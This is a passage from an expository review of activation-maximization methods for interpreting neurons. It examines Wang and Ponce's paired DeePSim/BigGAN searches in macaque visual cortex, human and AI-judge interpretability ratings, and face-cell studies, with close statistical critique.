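A search for maximal distance looks for the images in the invariant set that are farthest from the reference, and in a space with many dimensions, hardly any images are that far away. Suppose the invariant set within a generator's range were a sphere with 4,095 dimensions. Measured from the centre, more than 99% of its images would lie between 87° and 93° from the reference, but the search would go to the single image at 180°. Neither objective in Stretch-and-Squeeze depends on how often an image occurs in photographs or in the generator's ordinary output. A dark cup on a bright background may show that the cup unit doesn't need a bright cup on a dark background, but it doesn't show how often the unit responds to dark cups.

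Estimates of the set's size from such images are therefore hard to interpret. Tausani and colleagues took one unit, which responds to chickadees, and collected 500 invariant images for each of the three distances. A method that allows for curved sets estimated that the images varied in 10 to 30 dimensions, while a linear method needed 230 to 340 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation. Both estimates are far below 4,095, but 500 images can't span more than 499 dimensions, and all the images came from searches for the edge.

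The parts that stay the same across invariant images may be more informative than the parts that change, because the search would have gained distance by changing the stable parts too. In examples from hidden layers, Tausani and colleagues found that the invariant images kept one small region similar while the surroundings changed, and that this isolated the unit's pattern more clearly than preferred images did. But if the generator always draws another feature with the pattern, that feature will also stay the same.

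Suppose a search for the unit that responds to the centipede, the truck and the bridge starts from the centipede and reaches a truck at the same activation. This shows that the unit doesn't need an animal to respond. If no run reaches a bridge, we can conclude much less about the unit. The generator may be unable to draw bridges, or the search may have to pass through images with low activation to reach one. Trucks may also be farther from centipedes than bridges are under the distance measure the researcher chose.

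## One neuron steering two different generators

If a search never produces an image of a bridge, its generator may be unable to make one. A researcher can check this by repeating the search for the same unit with a generator that makes different things. Wang and Ponce did this with neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They used the firing rate at one recording site to guide two searches at once, one with a generator that mostly makes textures and the other with one that mostly makes objects.

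They recorded from three areas along the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. V1, the primary visual cortex, comes early and contains many neurons that respond to edges. V4 is an intermediate area, and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) comes later and responds to more complex shapes.

### A generator of textures and a generator of objects

The texture generator, DeePSim, is the one Nguyen and colleagues used. It takes a code of 4,096 CaffeNet activations as input, while the object generator, BigGAN, takes only 256 numbers. Half of those numbers specify a blend of ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, and the other half control features such as pose and size. BigGAN's images look like photographs of a single object, whereas most of DeePSim's contain no complete object.

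Wang and Ponce measured this difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which, like KID, is low when two collections of images are similar. The distance from ImageNet photographs was about 10 for BigGAN, 197 for DeePSim and 416 for white noise. Two other collections of real photographs, THINGS and COCO, scored 21.8 and 43.6. BigGAN's images are closer to ImageNet than these real photographs are, which suggests that BigGAN has learned features peculiar to ImageNet as well as what the world looks like.

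DeePSim is much better than BigGAN at reproducing a given picture. Wang and Ponce took 101 photographs and adjusted each generator's code to match them as closely as possible. The median pixel correlation between photograph and copy was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colours but put a single humanlike figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) attribute DeePSim's flexibility partly to codes unlike any in its training, which can produce images that resemble no particular object.

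### The closed loop

At the start of a session, Wang and Ponce chose one responsive site, located its receptive field (the part of the view that affects its firing) and placed the images there. Each generator supplied 30 starting images. The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 150 milliseconds without an image. Each image's score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Two separate copies of the evolutionary search CMA-ES, one for each generator, used the scores to propose new codes. The cycle repeated for 10 to 60 rounds, until the responses levelled off.

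Because the two generators' images alternated throughout the session, a drifting electrode or a tired monkey would have affected both searches about equally. Wang and Ponce also kept showing a fixed set of reference images to check that the recording was stable. They ran 170 paired sessions and kept 154 after dropping those that were unstable or too short.

These 154 sessions came from 87 electrode locations in two monkeys. Wang and Ponce used most locations once but returned to one of them nine times. Most recordings also combined the activity of several neighbouring neurons, so the sessions don't represent 154 individual neurons.

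### Success from V1 to PIT

A search counted as successful if responses in two consecutive rounds were significantly higher than in the first two rounds (P < 0.01).

| Area | Successful DeePSim searches | Successful BigGAN searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 (97%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| PIT | 67 of 106 (63%) | 65 of 106 (61%) |

With only ten sessions, the true success rate in V1 could be as high as about a quarter despite the observed zero. The criterion is also somewhat generous, since a noisy recording with dozens of rounds can easily have two good rounds in a row by chance. But the trend across areas was similar when Wang and Ponce used other criteria, and a difference as large as the one in V4 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

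The table counts improvements, which puts a generator that starts well at a disadvantage. BigGAN's first images activated the sites more than DeePSim's in all three areas, even V1. In V1 and V4, the DeePSim images caught up within a few rounds and then overtook BigGAN's. In PIT, BigGAN kept its lead longer, and the two ended up about level.

Rose and colleagues had earlier run more than 250 such experiments with DeePSim alone. Their success rate in the two monkeys fell from 97% and 91% at the border of V1 and V2 to 71% and 83% in inferotemporal cortex, where the searches also took longer. They attributed the slower progress to neurons that respond to more specific features. In the later study, DeePSim searches needed an average of 14 rounds in V4 and 22 in PIT to achieve most of their gain, while BigGAN searches were no slower in PIT than in V4. Where both searches succeeded in PIT, BigGAN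 took 17.7 rounds and DeePSim took 22.3. The neurons' preference for more specific features may therefore explain part of DeePSim's slowdown, but some of it was due to the generator.

### Equal averages from different images

To compare final responses, Wang and Ponce divided each session's responses by the highest round average that either generator reached. Both searches succeeded in 61 PIT sessions under a more lenient criterion of P < 0.05, and in those sessions the final average was 0.821 for DeePSim and 0.820 for BigGAN. In the 24 such sessions in V4, DeePSim's average was clearly higher, at 0.898 compared with 0.784 for BigGAN.

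The near-perfect tie in PIT is an average over sites. The reported errors imply that individual results varied by about 0.15 around each average, so some sites may have responded noticeably more to textures and others to objects. The comparison also excludes sites where the search succeeded with only one generator. Even so, many PIT sites responded strongly to both kinds of image.

The images looked very different. At one PIT site, BigGAN started with something like an alpaca and ended with a birdlike creature on grass, while DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface. The site's responses to the two final sets of images did not differ significantly. Wang and Ponce point out that the creature's neck has a curved edge much like the one in the DeePSim image. At another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with an orange-red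 patch in the same place.

With BigGAN alone, a researcher might have called the first site a bird detector. In an interview with John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang warns that a label such as "cat neuron" can be useful but can also be a trap. The DeePSim image contains no bird and activated the site about as strongly, so the site doesn't need a bird to respond. This follows even if we can't find anything the two images have in common.

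In follow-up experiments, some in two further monkeys, Wang and Ponce changed the code for BigGAN's final image in one direction at a time and measured the firing rate at each step. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 342 of 660 directions had a detectable effect. Of these, 52% gave a curve that rose and then fell, as expected near a peak, and 12% gave a steady ramp. After weaker searches, the shares were 25% and 36%, so the final image of a weak search is a poor guide to what activates a site most. The directions without a detectable effect may be invariances, but each image appeared only five to seven times, too few to reveal a small change.

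Average responses can also be equal when their timing differs. In PIT, the DeePSim images produced the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the BigGAN images did from 110 milliseconds onward. These differences roughly cancel over the window Wang and Ponce used. If they had measured activation over only the first 40 milliseconds of that window, the DeePSim textures would have produced the stronger response. If only the curved edge mattered to the response, and it were equally clear in both images, the responses should have had the same time course. The surroundings may therefore affect the later response.

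### Why agreement between generators counts for more

If a unit responds to a row of dark bars and a generator nearly always draws a truck around them, ten of its images are no better evidence than one that the unit responds to trucks. Images from another generator that draws the bars without trucks would show that the unit doesn't need a truck to respond.

Suppose that content the unit needs appears in 90% of displays, and that a given piece of irrelevant content appears in 30% because of the generator's biases. Seeing a piece of content in one display then triples the odds that the unit needs it. If two generators have unrelated biases, irrelevant content appears in both displays only 9% of the time, compared with 81% for content the unit needs, so seeing a piece of content in both multiplies the odds by nine.

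But DeePSim and BigGAN were both trained on ImageNet, so their biases are probably related. DeePSim's code also comes from CaffeNet, which was trained to classify the same photographs. Suppose that whenever one generator adds some irrelevant content, the other adds it 80% of the time. The content will then appear in both displays because of the generators' biases 24% of the time, and the ratio will fall from nine to 3.4, only slightly better than with a single generator.

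How much the shared photographs matter depends on what the two generators agree on. DeePSim rarely draws a complete bird, so it is unlikely to share BigGAN's tendency to put birds on grass. But both may well have learned that orange patches tend to be round, or that feathers surround a beak. Agreement on a small motif is therefore weaker evidence of the neuron's concept than agreement on a whole scene would be, and the two generators seem to agree on small motifs.

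### How much the paired images have in common

To see whether shared motifs were common beyond these two examples, Wang and Ponce looked for them across all their sessions. They first estimated which parts of the images mattered to each site. AlexNet divides an image into a 13-by-13 grid and computes a list of features for each cell. For each cell, they fitted a linear model that predicted the site's firing from that cell's features. A map of how well each cell predicted the firing gave them an *attribution mask*.

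Each site had one mask made from the DeePSim images and one from the BigGAN images. The median correlation between the two masks was 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the masks show only where the image content affects the response, not what that content is. A site whose receptive field covers the upper left of the image should give similar masks with both generators, even if it responds to a bird's neck in one set and an unrelated wheel in the other. Centring the images on the receptive field reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because receptive fields differ in size and their estimated positions are imprecise.

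In a related comparison that comes closer to content, Wang and Ponce took the best-predicting region of each mask and compared which AlexNet features predicted firing there. The median correlation was 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different sites. By their measure of effect size, a random same-site pair would have a higher correlation than a random different-site pair about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

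They also compared the most activating images directly, using features from a late layer of a ResNet-50 made robust to misleading images. The average similarity between a DeePSim set and a BigGAN set was 0.414 when both came from the same session and 0.397 when they came from different sessions. The difference of 0.017 is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the similarities are normally distributed, a pair from the same session will be more similar than a pair from different sessions about 56% of the time. This measure can't show whether two particular images came from the same site.

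The reported P value of 0.009 comes from a test that treats 23,562 (154 × 153) unmatched pairs as independent, although each session appears in hundreds of them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 154 matched pairs, and the difference is about 2.5 times their standard error. If repeated sessions at one location added no new information, the effective number of matched pairs would be closer to 87 and the difference would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline.

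Given the number of sessions in each area, 46% of the unmatched pairs combine two different brain areas. Rose and colleagues found that searches in V1 and V2 often produced colourless contours, while those in inferotemporal cortex produced features resembling faces, bodies and fruit. Images from one area may therefore resemble each other for reasons unrelated to any particular site, which would give matched pairs an advantage. Comparing each site only with others in the same area and the same monkey would remove it.

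Other features of the comparison may make the similarity look smaller than it is. The comparison includes failed searches, whose final images may show little of what activates the site. If the whole difference came from the 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded by the lenient criterion, the average difference in those sessions would be 0.030, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The generators' styles also differ so much that images with exactly the same motif would still be far from identical. In artificial units, which have no recording noise, images from the same generator for the same unit were the most similar, followed by images from different generators for the same unit, and then images for different units.

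Wang and Ponce then tried to bring out the important features more clearly by fitting a model to each search's images and responses and optimizing a new image for the model. Similarity rose by 0.125 to 0.539 for matched pairs and by 0.124 to 0.521 for unmatched pairs, so nearly all of the increase came from the procedure, regardless of site. Without the unmatched pairs, which work much like a null run, a reader might have taken a similarity of 0.539 as good evidence for a shared motif.

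Unmatched pairs correct for whatever the generators and the search add to all images, such as a centred composition, but not for what the generators add only alongside a particular feature. If a site responds to beaks and both generators draw feathers around them, the matched images will share feathers and the unmatched ones usually won't. The feathers would then count as evidence of what the site encodes, although they came from ImageNet.

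### A shared motif or unrelated concepts

Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for why a site responds equally to such different images. The site may be polysemantic, with each generator's images showing a different one of its concepts, or it may respond to a local motif that both generators can produce. They favour the local motif, but add that superposition may still occur at certain times in the response.

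If every site had unrelated concepts and each generator found a different one, matched images should be no more similar than unmatched images from comparable sites. Matched images are slightly more similar, which is some evidence that not every site is like this. But the difference is an average that very different populations of sites could produce. Every site might have a motif that raises the similarity by 0.017, or one site in five might have a motif that raises it by 0.085, about one standard deviation, while the other four respond to unrelated concepts.

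The small difference is also weak evidence against local motifs, because a motif that fills a twentieth of an image may determine the whole response but hardly affect a similarity score computed from the entire image. Wang and Ponce therefore also measured similarity patch by patch. Matched images had slightly more concentrated patches of similarity than unmatched ones, with average scores of 0.0017 and 0.0016. This fits a local motif better than a general resemblance, but the difference is again small.

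Across the 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the two generators' images were more similar when the site's firing had a similar time course for both. The correlation between image similarity and the difference in time course was −0.29. Differences in average firing rate didn't predict image similarity. Sites with matching time courses may have responded to the same motif in both sets of images, and the others to partly different content. The correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in similarity, so time course can't be used to sort individual sites into these two groups.

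Recording several neurons at once makes the choice harder. If one neuron near the electrode responds to curved edges and its neighbour responds to orange patches, the combined signal will look polysemantic even though neither neuron is. This is less of a problem because neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things, but the experiment can't rule it out.

The evidence supports a modest version of the local-motif account. On average, images made for the same site seem to share slightly more than images made for different sites, and in some examples the common part is easy to see. It is unknown how many sites respond to a single motif, or how much of the response the motif explains. Finding out would require changing one part of an image while leaving the rest alone, but a search through either generator usually changes many things together. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*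 (2024) reports recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex that used specially made objects. Researchers could vary the objects' shape, texture and pose independently, which makes it possible to attribute a change in firing to one property.

### Whether DeePSim is simply easier to steer

BigGAN is a deeper and more complicated network than DeePSim, so it may be harder to steer with a search. Its failures in V1 might therefore reflect only the difficulty of the search, not what V1 neurons encode. Wang and Ponce reply that DeePSim should then have produced stronger responses in every area. But its advantage disappeared in PIT, where they used the same search settings.

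The reply rules out an advantage that is the same for all neurons. Wang and Ponce used the same settings across areas but not across generators, because BigGAN needed much smaller steps. They tuned the step size on artificial units before the recordings.

A generator can also be easy to steer for one neuron and hard to steer for another. John reports that Wang compares the neuron to a patron and the generator to an artist, and imagines that they "speak different languages". The artist may be unable to paint what the patron wants, or may be able to paint it but misunderstand the request. Similarly, for a V1 neuron that responds to fine stripes, BigGAN may have no code that produces bare stripes, or it may have one that the search can't find. The search fails in both cases, and Wang and Ponce's measures of alignment (success rate, response level and speed) don't distinguish between them.

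Their own simulations show that distorting the search space can by itself make searches less successful. They took a simple bell-shaped response with a known peak of 1 and distorted the space around it with reversible networks of increasing depth, so the peak always remained reachable. The searches still ended at lower values when the network was deeper, even when they could follow the derivative.

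Artificial units are a useful comparison because they were tested with the same two generators. In paired runs on several image classifiers, DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN at every layer tested, both with evolutionary search and with the derivative. This was true even in the final layer, whose units represent the object categories BigGAN was trained to generate. The gap was smaller there than in earlier layers, but it was still larger in every network than in PIT. Any general advantage DeePSim has didn't produce higher final responses in PIT, so the result must depend partly on the neurons.

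Wang and Ponce attribute the artificial units' results to a known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture. But a higher activation doesn't by itself show that a unit encodes textures. DeePSim imposes a looser prior than BigGAN, and looser priors generally let a search reach higher activations. Unrestricted searches, for example, reach high activations with images that look like static. The number of search rounds may also matter. In deeper artificial layers, DeePSim took longer to overtake BigGAN. PIT searches were also slow with DeePSim, and neurons' responses are noisy, so some sessions may have ended before DeePSim could overtake BigGAN. This is less likely because Wang and Ponce stopped when responses levelled off, though a slow rise is hard to see in noisy data.

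The paper acknowledges that DeePSim and BigGAN differ in their architecture, in what they were trained to do and in how their codes represent images, and that the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters. "Texture" and "object" are convenient names for two sets of properties. A fairer test of texture against objects would keep the architecture and code size fixed and change only the training images.

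### A generator made from network features

One of those differences had attracted attention before the experiment. In *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019), Xiao and Kreiman used generators from the DeePSim family to find images for units in artificial networks, without access to the derivative. For most units, they found an image that activated the unit more than any of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs did. For one CaffeNet unit, the best photograph gave an activation of 40.55 and the optimized image gave 72.42.

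They wondered whether DeePSim had an advantage because its code consists of a classifier's features. Different classifiers tend to learn similar features, so a unit's activation might change simply, perhaps almost linearly, as the code changes. That would make it unusually easy to search the generator for images that activate artificial units, and perhaps neurons with similar features. They proposed BigGAN as one way to test the idea, because its code doesn't consist of a classifier's features.

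Xiao and Kreiman tested eight DeePSim generators, each of which inverts a different layer of CaffeNet, and a search that changed the pixels directly. Generators for most of the middle and later layers worked about equally well, whichever layer the target unit came from. They also worked for the output units of a classifier with a different design. The generator therefore doesn't have to invert the target unit's layer, or even a layer of the same network. But all eight generators used CaffeNet's features, so the comparison can't show whether a generator without any classifier features would work as well. The pixel search did badly except on units in an early layer, but it also used no learned information about images.

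Wang and Ponce's results for artificial units fit the conjecture, since DeePSim beat BigGAN at every layer, but DeePSim could also have won because it has a longer code and can draw more kinds of image. Another of their analyses counts against the proposed mechanism. They tested how well a linear formula could predict the activations of 21,096 CaffeNet units from each generator's code. For BigGAN, the predictions improved in deeper layers, mainly because of the numbers that specify the object category. For DeePSim, the relationship was weaker and showed no clear trend, even though its code comes from CaffeNet itself. Activation could still change linearly for small changes in the code, a possibility Xiao and Kreiman had mentioned.

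Wang and Ponce conclude that current networks lack the flexibility of PIT, because none of them responded to BigGAN's objects as well as they did to DeePSim's textures. But DeePSim was made from a classifier's features, so its images may activate other classifiers more effectively than they activate a monkey's neurons. If so, part of the gap between the networks and PIT would come from DeePSim, and the gap should shrink with a texture generator that has never used a classifier's features.

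## How people and models judge a shared meaning

Wang and Ponce compared a picture of a birdlike creature with one of a brown curved surface and noticed a similar curved edge in both. They found this edge by eye rather than from their recordings, and someone else might have noticed a shared colour instead, or nothing at all. Most interpretations of a unit include a subjective judgement like this. To make it less dependent on one person, researchers have tried giving sets of activating images to groups of people and, more recently, to AI models. However, in most of these tasks a judge can do well while being completely wrong about the unit.

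### Four tasks

Suppose a researcher shows someone the centipede, the truck and the bridge. She can ask what the pictures have in common, and the person might answer "rows of dark bars". She can ask the person to rate how clear the common theme is on a scale from 1 to 4. If she is studying a classifier's output unit, whose class she already knows, she can show one image at a time and ask which of several classes it belongs to. Or she can show two new photographs, say a picket fence and a pond, and ask which activates the unit more.

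Only the prediction task, with the fence and the pond, has an answer that depends on the unit. The researcher can measure the unit's activations for both, so someone with a mistaken idea of what the unit encodes can choose wrongly. People who name a theme or rate its clarity respond only to the pictures, and would give the same answer if the pictures had come from somewhere else. Recognizing a class has a correct answer, but that answer is the label the researcher started with.

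Until someone makes such a check, even a sensible name is only a hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues describe two of their DINOv3 features as heart-shaped and wing-like, but add that these descriptions are after-the-fact summaries to guide the reader.

### Predicting the more activating photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe were the first experiments on how well people can predict the activations of hidden units. They used channels of GoogLeNet, now an old classifier. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from near the top of the channel's activation range and one from near the bottom, and had to pick the one that activates the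 channel strongly.

The reference images were either photographs or images optimized with Olah and colleagues' version of activation maximization. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with optimized images. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

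Guessing gives 50%, which makes the two scores look closer than they are. If participants knew the answer in a share k of the trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 92% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and 82% to knowing it in 64%. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, some trials showed only one strongly activating image, as many publications do when they present a unit. Accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 65% with an optimized image. By the same formula, participants guessed in about 70% of the trials with one optimized image.

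Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Choosing channels that look especially interpretable made no significant difference, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain why participants did worse with the optimized images.

The reference photographs and the new ones came from the same collection, so part of the ten-point difference in favor of photographs may reflect what participants learned about the collection rather than the unit. If a channel responds to birds and most of the collection's birds sit on branches, a participant can choose correctly by looking for a branch. An optimized image that shows only feathers doesn't provide that clue. Borowski and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because people mostly want to explain how units respond to natural images. It is fair for that purpose, and the result counts against the claim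 that optimized images show more precisely what a unit responds to.

The pairs were also easy. Borowski and colleagues took them from opposite ends of the activation range to find out the best performance people could reach, and they proposed closer pairs for later work. A label that is much too broad can do well on easy pairs. Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and the collection is 10% pets, 20% other animals and 70% pictures without animals. A participant who believes the unit responds to all animals has to choose between a pet and a random picture that leaves the unit inactive. In 78% of trials that picture shows no animal, so the participant chooses correctly. In the other 22% both pictures show animals, so the participant has to guess. The participant therefore scores 89% with the wrong label, but would score 50% if every pair consisted of a dog and a bear.

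Participants could also predict activations without finding the images easy to understand. They reached 82% accuracy with the optimized images, but when asked how intuitive these were as explanations of strongly activating photographs, they gave ratings that varied widely and averaged neutral. After the experiment, the average had improved significantly for only one of three channels. The easiest channels seemed to involve clear object parts or shapes. The difficult ones had varied reference images, features that matched no human concept, or several possible common themes. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants picked the right photograph, and four participants said that their first gut feeling was the most reliable.

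A later paper, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), reports a large experiment on nine vision models with human participants. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability, and the newest models appeared to be harder to interpret than older ones. The researchers hoped their data would help others build automatic measures to replace human participants.

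Gu and colleagues have since given a vision-language model the participants' task, but with different units and pairs, so its scores can't be compared with people's. A model can work through thousands of units, which no group of participants could. But it has probably learned from similar photographs of birds on branches, so it may make the same mistakes as people.

### Recognizing a class in invariant images

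Tausani and colleagues used the recognition task to compare the invariances of two networks with human perception. They chose 12 ImageNet classes, including goldfish, candles, minibuses and cups, and took ten photographs from each. For each photograph, Stretch-and-Squeeze produced three invariant images for an ordinary ResNet-50 and three for the hardened version. Each set had one image from each of the pixel-distance, middle-layer and deep-layer searches.

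Twenty-five people recruited online each classified 540 images, including some of the original photographs and the units' preferred images. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a brief blank and then a burst of random coloured pixels. The participant clicked one of 12 class names. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

People recognized the invariant images from the hardened network far more often than those from the ordinary one, but the depth of the layer had opposite effects. For the hardened network, recognition was best when the search had maximized pixel distance, worse for the middle layer and worst for the deep layer. For the ordinary network, the deep-layer images were the most recognizable, and the middle-layer and pixel images did not differ significantly (p = 0.32). (The table of test results has the wrong sign for the ordinary network's deep and middle layers.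 The deep-layer images clearly beat the pixel images, which did about as well as the middle-layer ones, so the deep layer must have beaten the middle layer too.)

Tausani and colleagues conclude that this kind of hardening makes a network's tolerance of pixel changes more humanlike than its tolerance of more abstract changes. Preferred images alone would not have revealed the difference, because people recognized the hardened network's preferred images about as well as photographs. The conclusion may not extend to all hardened networks. When hardening limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, recognition stayed high or improved with depth, although other networks judged the images in that test.

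The search may account for part of the ordinary network's improvement with depth. In the larger experiment that used preferred images as references, 87% of the ordinary network's pixel-distance runs never met the criterion for stopping early, and the final images from those runs averaged 77% of the best photograph's activation. Of the deep-layer runs, 6% did not meet it, and their final images averaged 96%. If the same happened here, the pixel images may have been hard to recognize partly because they activated the unit less. This can't explain the hardened network's results, because its activations also increased with depth but recognition fell.

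None of these results measures a unit's semantic scope. If an image activates the cup unit as strongly as a photograph of a cup does, it falls within the unit's scope even if nobody sees a cup in it. A low recognition rate for such images therefore means that the unit's scope extends beyond what people can recognize as a cup. A high rate shows only that the search found images people call cups, which could happen whether the unit responds to every cup or only to a single brand of white mug.

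The list of choices also makes recognition easier than naming. Six of the 12 classes are animals and six are objects, so someone who can tell only that a picture shows an animal will be right one time in six, twice as often as by guessing. An orange smear is enough to pick "goldfish" from this list, but few people would call it a goldfish without the list. Nobody can write such a list for hidden units or most recorded neurons, because they have no known class.

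### Rating how clear a theme is

Researchers who study hidden units often ask for names and ratings instead. Zhou and colleagues did this for 100 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3. For each feature, the judges saw a square of four images from each of three methods, without knowing which method had made them. They described the shared concept in a few words and gave it a score from 1 to 4. The judges were four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. Their average scores were:

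| Judge | Guided diffusion | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

All six judges preferred guided diffusion, which Zhou and colleagues developed. Their paper reports average human scores of 2.92 for guided diffusion, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the four people's scores in the table average 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. Guided diffusion ranks first either way, but the recalculated averages put MACO second instead of DiffExplainer.

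The size of guided diffusion's lead over MACO depends mostly on one person. Person 3 scored guided diffusion 2.55 points higher, while the differences for the other three people were 0.13, 0.34 and 0.42, an average of 0.30. Person 3 gave MACO an average score of 1.02, and Person 1 gave it 2.77. If Person 3 used whole numbers, as the AI models had to, at least 98 of the 100 MACO sets got the lowest possible score from that person.

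They may have been judging different things. On this scale, a 1 means either that no shared concept is visible or that the images are too unclear or uninformative, while a 4 requires both a very clear concept and "visually informative" images. A judge who scores a sharp set higher than a murky set with the same theme is therefore following the instructions.

The AI models' instructions also described the four images as "related" and asked for the concept they point to. This encourages a model to find one theme even if a polysemantic unit produces, say, a face, a car and two things in between. The model can still give a low score, but it has no way to report two clear themes.

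Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the judges' descriptions agreed. They used CLIP to turn each description into a list of numbers and computed how much these varied, giving more weight to descriptions with high scores. The variance was 0.251 for guided diffusion, 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO, where lower variance means closer agreement. Closer agreement is better, but judges may agree because they all noticed either what the unit responds to or what the generator tends to draw. If a generator put green grass in every picture, six judges could agree on grass for all 100 features.

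GPT-5.4 used the same scale to rate guided-diffusion images for 100 sparse autoencoder features and 100 single neurons. Features averaged 2.90 and neurons 2.24, and 74% of features scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of neurons. GPT-5.4 was the only judge, so differences in strictness between judges can't explain the gap.

Zhou and colleagues see the gap as consistent with superposition, since four images for a neuron that mixes several concepts should have less in common. But a neuron that responds to one small texture might also get a low score, because its four pictures could lack an obvious common subject. The choice of units may also have contributed to the gap. The 100 features in the main study had high activations. If the same features were used in this comparison, as the identical average of 2.90 from GPT-5.4 suggests, they had an advantage over randomly chosen neurons.

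### How much of a rating comes from realism

Guided diffusion uses a generator trained on photographs, while MACO adjusts pixels directly, so some of the difference in their ratings is probably due to how the pictures look. If Person 3 marked MACO down for poor pictures and the other three people largely ignored picture quality, then, roughly estimated from the table, clearer concepts would account for about 0.3 points of guided diffusion's lead, and realism for most of the remaining 0.56. This is speculative, because nobody knows how the judges chose their scores.

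Realism doesn't guarantee a high rating. DiffExplainer nearly matched guided diffusion on NRQM, one of the automatic quality scores, yet three of the four people rated it below MACO. However, DiffExplainer came last on QualiCLIP, so its images may have had flaws that its NRQM score didn't reflect.

To separate realism from meaning, researchers could blur the guided-diffusion images until they looked as poor as MACO's and ask for new ratings. As a kind of null run, they could also assemble sets of four sharp images made for four different features, to see how high a set can score from image quality and chance resemblance alone. Adding top-activating photographs would also help. Borowski and colleagues used photographs as a simple baseline and found that they beat the optimized images. The blinded ratings compared only generated images, so they can't show whether guided diffusion improves on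 photographs.

### Face cells and the word "face"

When people name a unit from its images, they can choose a name that fits the images but not the unit, or they can find no name even though the images share something the unit responds to. Neuroscientists have met both problems with *face cells*, neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects.

In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from 371 sites in eight macaques while showing them photographs of objects in which people see a face and photographs of the same kinds of object without the illusion. Face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces. The more a site preferred real faces to other objects, the more it tended to prefer illusory faces to their matched objects, with a correlation of 0.7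 in central inferotemporal cortex and 0.61 in anterior inferotemporal cortex. Someone who saw only the activating images could reasonably conclude that these sites respond to whatever looks like a face.

Human ratings didn't support that conclusion. People had scored 200 illusory faces by how easily they could see a face in them. These scores explained about 0% of the variation in the responses of face-selective sites in the central part and about 2% in the anterior part. Sharma and colleagues also compared the ten least convincing illusory faces with the ten most face-like ordinary objects, which people had rated almost equally. The sites still responded more to the illusory faces.

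The researchers then cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the pieces, which reduced the average human rating from 7.2 out of 10 to 1.8. The difference between illusory faces and matched objects, measured in standard deviations, shrank to 15% of its original size in people's ratings, but only to 37% in the central sites and 57% in the anterior ones. When the quarters appeared one at a time, those that contained the "eyes" preserved 75% of the central sites' preference and 78% of the anterior sites', but only 15.5% of the difference in people's ratings. Seen alone, such an "eye" is just part of an object, such as a dark hole in a leather belt.

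Arrangement still had some influence, since shuffling weakened the sites' preference. But shuffling also weakened the preference of sites that weren't selective for faces, and by just as much in the anterior part. The results may also not carry over fully to real faces, because earlier experiments found that face cells respond less to upside-down faces, which contain the same parts as upright ones.

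The name "face" is still useful for ordinary photographs. Sharma and colleagues call a site face-selective if its average response to faces is more than one standard deviation above its average response to other objects. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of equal width, someone relying on the name would correctly predict which image gets the stronger response in at least 76% of random face-object pairs. For pairs of an illusory face and an ordinary object, the average differences of 0.30 and 0.53 standard deviations correspond to only 58% and 65%.

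Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) report the opposite problem in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. They asked whether face neurons represent the concept of a face or visual features that faces happen to contain. They evolved synthetic images to activate the neurons strongly, then showed the images to people. People consistently judged them to be different from real faces, and only slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons. Face neurons responded more to natural images that people rated as more face-like, but this relationship did not hold for the evolved images.

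No familiar name fits the evolved images, so someone who saw only those images might decide that the neurons had no coherent preference. A generator that draws faces badly could explain why the images don't look like faces, but not why the neurons respond to them. Bardon and colleagues conclude that visual features describe these neurons better than categories do. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, a summary of the study, calls for more quantitative theories in place of "word models".

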